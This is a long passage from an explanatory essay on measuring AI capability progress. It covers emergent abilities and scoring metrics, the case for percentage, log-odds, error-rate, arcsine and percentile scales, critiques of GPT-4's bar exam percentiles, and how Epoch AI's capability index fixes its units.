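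Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, still counted only exact successes but measured the success rate more finely. They let a model attempt each problem up to 100,000 times and stopped after one or two successes. If the second success came on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate was 2 ÷ 40,000, or 0.005%. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

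Hu and colleagues then combined the power rule with a standard law for the loss. If the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the success rate should be

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants that the researchers fit to the smaller models. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line. The fitted line predicted the success of a model with 2.4 billion parameters at writing computer code to within 0.05%, before the researchers trained it. This is the kind of prediction Wei had asked for. On several other tasks, however, success improved faster than the law allowed. Those curves were smooth but still accelerated after the rescaling. The method also requires tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice tests.

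Scores on multiple-choice tests were hard to predict for a different reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of a score step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. They began with the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probability to probability only rescales the values, so the rank correlations did not change.

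The correlations dropped at the next step, when the researchers divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options. Only about 40% of the questions then had a correlation above 0.75. This score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate as models grow. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer is 0.4 either way, so that number alone can't determine whether the model answers correctly. Although the Brier score is continuous, it did not restore the lost predictability.

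*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) had more success with a different approach. Training small models further on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and the researchers fitted a law to this shift. They used it to predict the loss at which the ability would appear without the extra training, and on four tasks they were accurate to within 0.1 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. On one of the four, a set of maths problems, three of the models they used had already passed the point where the ability appears.

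### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

Some thresholds remain when researchers abandon all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its results on twelve test sets. Scores improved from the start on eight of them. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

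Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it does not apply to other developers' models.

Scores rose gradually once the loss had passed this threshold, so the threshold marks a change in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump. If the score was truly flat before the threshold, a smooth change of scale cannot remove the bend in the curve, because rescaling zero progress still gives zero.

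The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the exam. Lower Brier scores are better. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model can answer the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has become less confident in its guesses.

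Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the LaMDA results of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They estimate that only the largest model beat the guessing level on the four tasks shown, so the smooth curve below that level did not reflect any ability to do the tasks. This estimate depends on their guess about how the earlier researchers had adjusted the scores for the number of options. If the estimate is right, the continuous score hid the jump because it measured something other than the ability to do the tasks.

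Wei also found a case where the loss itself changes abruptly. On the task of transcribing phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss on the correct answer has a large kink, and several scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size.

### Averages, luck and the dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much the scoring rule explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run.

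*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a separate case in which several continuous measures of a small model's behaviour, including the length and variety of the words it produced, changed abruptly together. Abrupt changes in several measures at once are hard to attribute to any single scoring rule.

Averaging can also create or hide a jump without any change of scale. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy questions got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat until results on the easy questions began to improve again, and then it rose sharply. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language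 Model Training* (2025) describes the opposite effect. A model improves abruptly many times during training, but at different times for different examples, so averaging across examples produces a smooth loss curve. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that each skill developed smoothly.

Luck in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to do addition, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting state and the order of its training data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into a group of models that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful models grew more gradually.

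The researchers found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They replaced part of its final layers with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around that level or above. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

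The gap between two groups of scores also depends on the scale, since converting the scores to evenly spaced ranks would close it. But in this case the answers themselves differ, because only one group of models gives valid ones. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so a single series of models cannot show whether a jump came from greater size or from a lucky run.

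## Which scale is justified for a success rate: percentage, log-odds, error rate or percentile?

The right scale for a success rate depends on what the test is for and on how success comes about. When a model's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, the model solves a tenth more tasks, its odds of success rise elevenfold, and its error rate falls tenfold. All three figures correctly describe the same improvement.

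### Percentages, when every task counts the same

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a day and gains $2 from each one that a model handles correctly. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% is worth $200 a day, and so is raising it from 80% to 90%. The company's gain is a linear rescaling of the success rate, so a model that is two years ahead of the trend in percentage points is also two years ahead in dollars. This remains true if each failure costs the company a fixed amount, which changes only how much each percentage point is worth and the success rate at which the company breaks even.

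The argument fails if the value of a success depends on the success rate. If the company has to check every answer by hand until errors fall below 1%, most of the savings come from the last few percentage points of improvement. It also fails if the tasks differ in value, since the last tasks a model learns to do may be worth far more than the first.

Ballou (2009) points out in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that percentages are a flawed scale of ability because questions differ unevenly in difficulty. Three models released a year apart might score 73%, 88% and 95% on an easy test, so progress would seem to halve. On a hard test they might score 5%, 12% and 27%, so progress would seem to double. In log-odds, they score 1, 2 and 3 on the easy test and −3, −2 and −1 on the hard one, a gain of one unit a year on both.

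### Log-odds, when odds multiply

Those invented scores follow a pattern that real tests may or may not follow. It is easiest to derive for games.

Suppose Ann beats Bob twice for every loss, and Bob beats Cai three times for every loss. A natural guess is that Ann will beat Cai six times for every loss. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule, that odds multiply along a chain of players, to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. The rule is enough to fix a scale. Pick any player as a reference, and call player i's odds of beating that reference the strength π_i. Then

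odds of i against j = (odds of i against the reference) × (odds of the reference against j) = π_i ÷ π_j

so the chance that i beats j is π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of i against j = ln π_i − ln π_j

Each player now has a single number, and only the gap between two players' numbers determines their odds. A gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that multiplying every strength by the same amount does not change the chances. The zero of the log scale is therefore arbitrary.

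Elo ratings have the same form in different units:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. The formula works for any comparison with a winner. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. That is a log-odds gap of 0.86, or about 149 Elo points.

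A test question can also take the place of an opponent. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are then θ − δ. This is the simplest model in item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer abilities and difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If two AI models differ by 1 in ability, their log-odds differ by 1 on every question, easy or hard, because δ cancels.

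The difficulty cancels on single questions but not in a total score. Suppose half the questions on a test have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3. A model that improves from ability 0 to ability 1 raises its total from 50% to 55%, a gain of only 0.2 in log-odds. Improving from 3 to 4 raises the total from 75% to 87%, a gain of about 0.8. Researchers who convert a benchmark's overall percentage to log-odds may therefore see an acceleration even when ability in Rasch's model rises steadily. The cancelling also fails if some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

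Odds don't have to multiply, either. In the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, each player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, and the better performance wins. If Ann beats Bob 84.1% of the time and Bob beats Cai equally often, Ann's chance of beating Cai is 97.7% under this model and 96.6% under Bradley–Terry. Telling the two models apart would take roughly a thousand games. Hamilton and colleagues say the two usually fit data about equally well.

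The difference between the bell-curve and log-odds scales matters more at extreme success rates. Rates of 50%, 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.87% are equally spaced on the bell-curve scale, but the gaps between them in log-odds are 1.7, 2.1 and 2.8. Progress that is steady on the bell-curve scale therefore speeds up in log-odds.

### How a test could earn equal steps

You can add the lengths of two rods by laying them end to end, but you can't combine two models' abilities this way. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that you can still derive a scale with equal steps from the order of the results alone, if two separate factors jointly produce those results. Their theory is called additive conjoint measurement.

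On a test, the two factors are the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of questions X, and its successor scores 60% on a harder set Y. The gain in ability exactly offsets the extra difficulty of Y. Suppose also that the successor scores 80% on X, and the model after that scores 80% on Y. The second gain offsets the same extra difficulty, so the two gains are equal. This reasoning depends only on which scores are equal, so it would give the same answer if the testers recorded log-odds or letter grades.

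The answer is worth having only if other pairs of question sets agree with it. That requires several conditions. One is that a model that does better than another on one set must do better on every set. Another is called double cancellation. If model A does at least as well on Y as model B does on X, and B does at least as well on Z as model C does on Y, then A must do at least as well on Z as C does on X. To see why, treat each result as ability plus easiness:

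A + Y ≥ B + X and B + Z ≥ C + Y

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and Y leaves A + Z ≥ C + X.

When these and some technical conditions hold, there are numbers for ability and easiness whose sums put all the results in the right order, and only linear rescalings of those numbers keep this additive form. The size of a jump on a straight-line trend would then no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Perline, Wright and Wainer stress in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that the theory does not specify which transformation of the success rate gives this additive form. It is log-odds in Rasch's model, but it could also be the bell-curve scale or something else.

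Perline and colleagues tried this on records of 490 released prisoners, treating nine yes-or-no facts about each person, such as a history of drug use, as questions on a test. A computer program searched for the transformation that made the results most nearly additive. Its scores for people had a correlation of 0.997 with Rasch's scores. But the program had only eight groups of people to place, so a high correlation was not hard to get. In a further check, six of the nine questions changed in difficulty between low and high scorers.

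Checks like this are uncommon. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them. Domingue (2014) did apply an improved version of such a check to a reading test, in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*. With AI models, even the requirement of a consistent order can fail. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams OpenAI tried, but scored 30 to GPT-3.5's 36 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest. The gap is a single question, so it may have been luck. A lasting reversal, with one model better at mathematics and another at writing, would rule out any single additive scale for both subjects.

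Even a model that fits the data perfectly doesn't determine a single scale. Ballou explains that one can replace every ability θ by an increasing function of θ, change the curve to compensate, and predict every answer exactly as before. For example, Bradley–Terry strengths are the exponentials of log strengths, and their ratios predict the same results as differences in log strength. If a player's log strength rises by 1 a year, their strength multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so steady progress in log strength is exponential growth in strength.

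### Error rates, when one mistake ruins the job

Some jobs consist of many steps and end at the first mistake. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the first mistake comes at step k with probability (1 − ε)^(k−1) × ε, and the average value of k is 1 ÷ ε. A model with an error rate of 1% per step makes its first mistake at step 100 on average, and one with an error rate of 0.1% at step 1,000. The second model's success rate per step is only 0.9 percentage points higher, but it can do jobs ten times as long.

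For such work, minus the logarithm of the error rate ε is a sensible scale, because equal increases on it multiply the average run length by equal amounts. It is closely related to log-odds, because the average number of successful steps before the first mistake is 1 ÷ ε − 1, which equals (1 − ε) ÷ ε, the odds of success on one step. At a success rate of 99%, the log-odds are 4.595 and minus the log of the error rate is 4.605.

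Log-odds and minus the log of the error rate give very different results when success is rare. Going from 0.1% to 1% success adds 2.3 to the first but only 0.009 to the second. The tenfold gain matters a great deal if people can easily check answers and need only one good one, as when searching for a mathematical proof. The average number of independent attempts until the first success is one divided by the success rate, so the logarithm of the success rate is the natural scale in such cases. OpenAI averaged this logarithm over a set of programming problems and accurately predicted GPT-4's result from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

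The case for the error-rate scale weakens if models can recover from mistakes. A model that corrects nine out of ten of its errors can work ten times as long before an error goes uncorrected, even if its error rate per step stays the same. The argument also doesn't apply to tasks without a chain of steps. Labelling a photograph is one decision, and someone sorting holiday pictures may care only about the number of wrong labels.

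Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't matter much. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, has a reputation as a breakthrough. AI Impacts compared it with the previous two years of the contest using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. On none of these scales did it find a jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate.

### Equal noise and the arcsine scale

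A statistician might instead want a scale on which luck has the same effect at every success rate. If a model answers n independent questions, each with a chance p of success, its score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). On 100 questions, that is 5 percentage points at a success rate of 50% but 1 point at 1%.

A rescaling f multiplies small deviations by its slope f′(p). To make the noise equal everywhere, the slope has to be proportional to 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), so

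f(p) = ∫ dp ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Substituting p = sin²u gives dp = 2 sin u cos u du, and the square root becomes sin u cos u. The integral is then ∫ 2 du = 2u, or

f(p) = 2 arcsin √p

On this scale the standard deviation is about 1 ÷ √n, except at success rates very close to 0% or 100%. The scale runs from 0 to π, about 3.14. The step from 50% to 60% is 0.20 long, and the step from 90% to 100% is 0.64 long.

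The arcsine scale is useful for judging whether a gain could be luck. The argument for it concerns only the variation in scores, so it gives no reason to think that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. Log-odds are noisier near 0% and 100%. On 100 questions, their standard deviation is about 0.2 at a success rate of 50% and about 1 at 1%, so an apparent jump in log-odds near either end needs more evidence.

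### Guessing, faulty questions and perfect scores

Guessing raises scores on a multiple-choice test. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, found that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on a practice US bar exam, where guessing yields 25%. GPT-4 later scored about 75.7%. Without correcting for guessing, the gain is 1.12 in log-odds.

If a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random with a chance c of being right, one can remove the effect of guessing by using

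ln((p − c) ÷ (1 − p))

With c at 25%, the gain rises to 1.41. But GPT-3.5 could often rule out some wrong answers even when it did not pick the right one. Bommarito and Katz found that the right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time. If the model had guessed at random on every question it could not answer, those figures would have been about 67% and 83%.

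Faulty questions can cap benchmark scores below 100%. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so a perfect model scores 95%. A rise from 90% to 94% is a gain of 0.55 in ordinary log-odds. Relative to the 95% ceiling, the model's shortfall drops from 5 percentage points to 1, and the gain in log-odds is 1.65. An analyst who doesn't know about the faulty questions would underestimate the gain by two-thirds.

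Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers often leave such results out. Perline and colleagues dropped the eight people with perfect scores, and OpenAI restricted its analysis of programming problems to those that every model solved at least once. Another common solution is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. A model that improves from 99 to 100 right answers out of 100 then gains 1.1 in log-odds, but one that improves from 990 to 1,000 out of 1,000 gains 3.1. Both models go from 99% to 100%, but the size of the jump depends on the length of the test.

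Games have the same problem when one side always wins. Hamilton and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry strengths are finite only if, however the players are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If chess programs never lost to people, we could not tell from games between them how large the gap in strength was.

### Percentiles, when the comparison group is the point

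A model's percentile is the share of a group that scores lower than the model. It is the right scale for measuring how many people a model outperforms, for example in a contest for a fixed number of places. How much an improvement raises the percentile depends on how many people have scores between the model's old score and its new one, so a small improvement where scores are crowded can raise it more than a large improvement where they are sparse.

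Suppose ability in a population follows a bell curve, and AI models improve by half a standard deviation every year, from two standard deviations below average to two above. The table gives each model's percentile and its discontinuity in percentile points, measured against the average rate since the first model.

| Year | Ability in standard deviations | Percentile | Gain in percentile points | Discontinuity in years |
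|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2 | | |
| 1 | −1.5 | 7 | 4.4 | |
| 2 | −1.0 | 16 | 9.2 | +1.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 31 | 15.0 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 19.1 | +1.0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 69 | 19.1 | +0.6 |
| 6 | +1.0 | 84 | 15.0 | +0.1 |
| 7 | +1.5 | 93 | 9.2 | −0.3 |
| 8 | +2.0 | 98 | 4.4 | −0.7 |

The same steady progress looks fast across the early models and then seems to slow down. In the four years before the table begins, a model improving at this pace would have risen only from the 0.003rd percentile to the 2nd, and people comparing it with humans might have seen no progress.

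GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, became one of the best-known examples of an AI jump. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for these percentiles. The 90th percentile roughly matches charts from the February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed in July. Martínez estimated where the same two scores would fall in other groups:

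| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported figures | 10th | 90th | 80 |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 67 |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 60 |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 45 |

The percentiles in the last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. The abstract lists GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but the detailed table gives that figure for a score of 300, not 298. The gain was 85 exam points in every row, so the differences between rows come almost entirely from the choice of comparison group. Martínez also doubted the score of 298, because GPT-4's essay graders did not use the official marking guide.

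The gain on the bar exam looks smaller in percentages than in percentiles. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives success rates of 50% for GPT-3.5, 75% for GPT-4 and 68% for the average candidate. GPT-4 was only 7 points above that average, but human scores cluster there, so the 25-point gain moved it past most candidates. Percentiles can also hide progress. On Codeforces, a programming contest with Elo-like ratings, GPT-4 scored 392 and GPT-3.5 scored 260. If the ratings work like chess ratings, GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5 about twice for every loss, but OpenAI lists both models as below the 5th percentile.

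A hypothetical chess program shows what happens over a longer period. It starts at an Elo rating of 900 and gains 150 points a year, in a population of players whose ratings average 1500 with a standard deviation of 300. Its percentiles are those in the table on steady progress. After eight years it is rated 2100, above 98% of the players. After four more years it is rated 2700, at the 99.997th percentile. Its percentile can then barely rise because there is almost no one left to pass, even though its Elo rating still gains 150 points a year.

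Real chess programs have followed a similar course. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs became stronger than every human player. After that, a chart of their percentile among humans would stay at 100, although newer programs kept beating older ones. The Elo record that AI Impacts examined covers the years when programs were passing human players and the years after.

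### Winning a game and answering questions

All these scales describe how often a model succeeds at particular tasks. Even if a model's log-odds of answering mathematics questions correctly rise by equal steps, its mathematical ability may not. The questions are only a proxy for that ability, and equal steps in log-odds could correspond to unequal steps in ability. Ballou quotes the psychometrician Wendy Yen, who argued in 1986 that nobody had shown any measurement scale to be linearly related to an underlying trait of achievement. One difficulty, in her view, is that the thing being learned keeps changing. A child learns the names of letters one day and their sounds another, and it is hard to say how many units apart those achievements are.

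The objection is much weaker for games. Being good at chess more or less means winning chess games, so a rating built from wins and losses measures the ability itself. People may still doubt such a rating at the extremes. A program could beat a grandmaster a thousand times for every loss largely because it never blunders, and some players would want a measure of chess skill to give more credit for finding brilliant moves.

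Most AI benchmarks resemble school exams more than chess tournaments. A company that uses a coding model wants working software. The model's log-odds of passing a set of coding questions could rise by the same amount every year, while the amount of software it can deliver without help barely changes for years and then grows tenfold in a single year.

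## Where do the equal steps of a capability index come from?

An index built from dozens of benchmarks can keep rising after scores on any one of them reach the ceiling. Its designers still have to decide how far apart to place two models that score 50% and 60% on the same benchmark. In the ECI, the choice of a single curve mostly determines that distance.

### From scores to points

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

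expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b, also called discrimination, controls how steeply the expected score rises with capability. The link function σ is the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, as Rasch did for school tests, but treats each benchmark like a single question and gives it its own slope.

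Solving the formula for capability gives

C_m − D_b = log-odds of the score ÷ α_b

The difficulty cancels when two models take the same benchmark, so the gap between their ECI scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by the slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If one model scores 25% on it and another 72%, their log-odds are −1.10 and 0.94. Dividing the difference of 2.04 by 0.21 gives a gap of 9.7 ECI points.

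WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08. Two models at 140 and 150 on the index should score 39% and 59% on it. Their log-odds differ by 0.81, and dividing that by the slope again gives about 10 points. A gain of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and a gain of 20 on WeirdML therefore count as the same improvement.

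A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a short range of capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar formula for single questions and rules out negative slopes, because they would make a better model less likely to answer correctly.

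Real scores don't follow the curves exactly. In data that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extended thinking) both had an ECI of 138.1, but on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude scored 36%. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and reports a range of plausible values for each model. The calculation uses no release dates, so a steady rise in the index over time isn't built into the method.

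According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known rates of faulty questions before the fit. The first version of FrontierMath had a 43% error rate in its three easier tiers. With the correction, a rise in score from 30% to 50% on those tiers produces more than twice the log-odds gain it would without it.

### What the scores can determine

Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the formula's expected scores unchanged, because (α ÷ 2) × (2C − 2D) equals α × (C − D). Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's unit or zero point, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is true of ability scales in item response theory generally.

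Somebody has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 (on its high reasoning setting) scored 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts its results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

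The paper's scores convert to the early index's scores fairly well. If we rescale the paper's scores linearly so that GPT-5's high setting and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match their index scores of 149.6 and 130, GPT-4.5 moves from 2.09 to 136.5, the same as its index score. OpenAI's o3 moves from 2.51 to 146.4, but its index score was 144.3. The two fits probably used different sets of benchmark results, and new data can change the distances between old models.

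Once we assume the logistic curve, linear rescalings are the only freedom left. Suppose a rescaling f, with a new difficulty D′ and a new slope α′, predicts the same scores on a benchmark. The logistic curve never gives the same score for two different inputs, so the inputs must match:

α′ × (f(C) − D′) = α × (C − D)

f(C) = (α ÷ α′) × (C − D) + D′

The second line is the equation of a straight line in C, so each benchmark allows only a linear rescaling of the capabilities of the models tested on it. If two benchmarks share at least two models of different capability, the rescaling must be the same for both. With enough overlap between benchmarks, the same linear rescaling applies to every model.

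That proof requires every benchmark to follow the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve of any shape, Ballou's argument about school tests applies. After any order-preserving change to the capabilities, we can redraw the curves so that all the predicted scores stay the same. The table shows three models' expected scores on the two benchmarks, and two sets of capabilities that fit those scores perfectly.

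| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 4% | 25% | 72% |
| WeirdML | 23% | 39% | 59% |
| Capability with logistic curves | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Capability with freely drawn curves | 130 | 145 | 150 |

If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady when measured with the logistic curves, but with the freely drawn curves the second year's gain was a third of the first year's.

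Psychometricians have a method for such cases called Mokken scaling. It assumes that more able test-takers do at least as well as less able ones on every question, but it doesn't assume a particular curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer. It can rank test-takers but cannot measure the distances between them.

### Are equal points equally impressive?

Epoch AI intends equal steps on the index to be equally impressive, at least in theory. According to its *FAQ*, a change in the trend's slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down, but other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the index.

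One objection is that the equal steps come from the logistic curve, not from studying AI models. On every benchmark, the curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% the same size as a rise from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. IQ scores have the same weakness. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 is as long as the step from 130 to 145 because the test designers chose a bell curve.

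The objection is right about where the distances come from, but they also have some empirical support. Equal gains in ECI mean equal gains in log-odds on any given benchmark, and real scores could have departed badly from that pattern but didn't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, with one number for each model, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that had results for more than 40 models. There is much less support for the claim that gains equal in log-odds are equally impressive.

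The same paper includes one rough comparison between the index and people's impressions, and the two did not match. Many people found the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But in a fit that included older models, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 measured 1.0 units and the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only 0.6. The researchers suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. It is also possible that equal steps in log-odds don't feel equally impressive. The current index leaves out models from before 2023 because of the sparse data, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

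### Other curves fit about as well

The researchers behind the index did not choose the logistic curve because of a theory about AI. They supposed that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and used the logistic curve as a smooth approximation. They also tried the simpler idea directly, with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

expected score = α_b × (C_m − D_b), limited to the range from 0 to 1

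In cross-validation, which tests a formula on scores left out of the fit, the two curves did about equally well. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line 86.8%, and both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Two other statistics somewhat favored the logistic curve, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the result as a tie.

The two curves can still give different distances between models. On the clipped line, going from 80% to 90% is the same gain as going from 50% to 60%. On the logistic curve, it is twice as large. The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where the clipped line can't separate models at all, and little in the middle, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. An index with benchmarks of many difficulties can usually place a model using tests on which it scores somewhere in the middle, so the choice of curve probably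 affects the index less than any single benchmark would suggest. But the paper compares only how well the curves predict scores, and two curves that predict equally well could still give different slope ratios.

Replacing each ECI score with the model's rank discards the distances between scores, but the chart looks similar because scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. The chart therefore isn't dominated by enormous gaps or tight clusters in the scores, which is another sign that the broad picture is stable.

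Progress can speed up on the scores but not on the ranks, even when the two have a correlation of 0.97. They have this correlation in a long list of models where neighbours are 1 point apart in the lower half and 3 points apart in the upper half. If the models came out in order, one a week, the ranks would rise steadily, while the scores would rise three times as fast in the upper half as in the lower. Ranks would also be a poor index because a company could make progress look ten times faster by releasing ten small upgrades instead of one large one.

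The shape of a benchmark's curve also depends on how difficult its writers made the questions. If a model answers a question correctly whenever its capability exceeds the question's difficulty, its score is the share of questions with difficulty below its capability. As capability rises, this share follows a logistic curve only if the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped.

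The invented test with bands of 10, 10, 10 and 40 questions violates that assumption. The models taking it improved by the same amount each year, but in percentage points the fourth model looked three years ahead of schedule. Converting the scores to log-odds reduces the error to 1.5 years. Combining many benchmarks helps if the bands with the most questions lie at different levels of capability.

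### How the choice of benchmarks stretches the scale

Distances in the index also depend on the slopes, which are hard to estimate for new benchmarks. Suppose models gain 10 points a year, so their log-odds rise by 1 a year on older benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and by 2 a year on a new, harder benchmark with a slope of 0.2. If the fit estimates the new slope correctly, the index still shows a gain of 10 points a year. But if too few models have been tested on both the old and new benchmarks, the fit may put the new slope at 0.1, and the index would then show progress speeding up to 20 points a year when it had stayed at 10.

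Such connections can rest on few scores. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Few models did well on the newest benchmarks, and the researchers thought the fit probably overestimated their difficulty.

The kind of ability that the benchmarks test can change too. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If most of the hard benchmarks involve coding and mathematics, a company that concentrates on those subjects will see its models rise faster at the top of the index than they would with a more varied set of benchmarks. Critics have suggested that this may explain the speed-up that the index shows in 2024. Epoch AI now publishes separate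 indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

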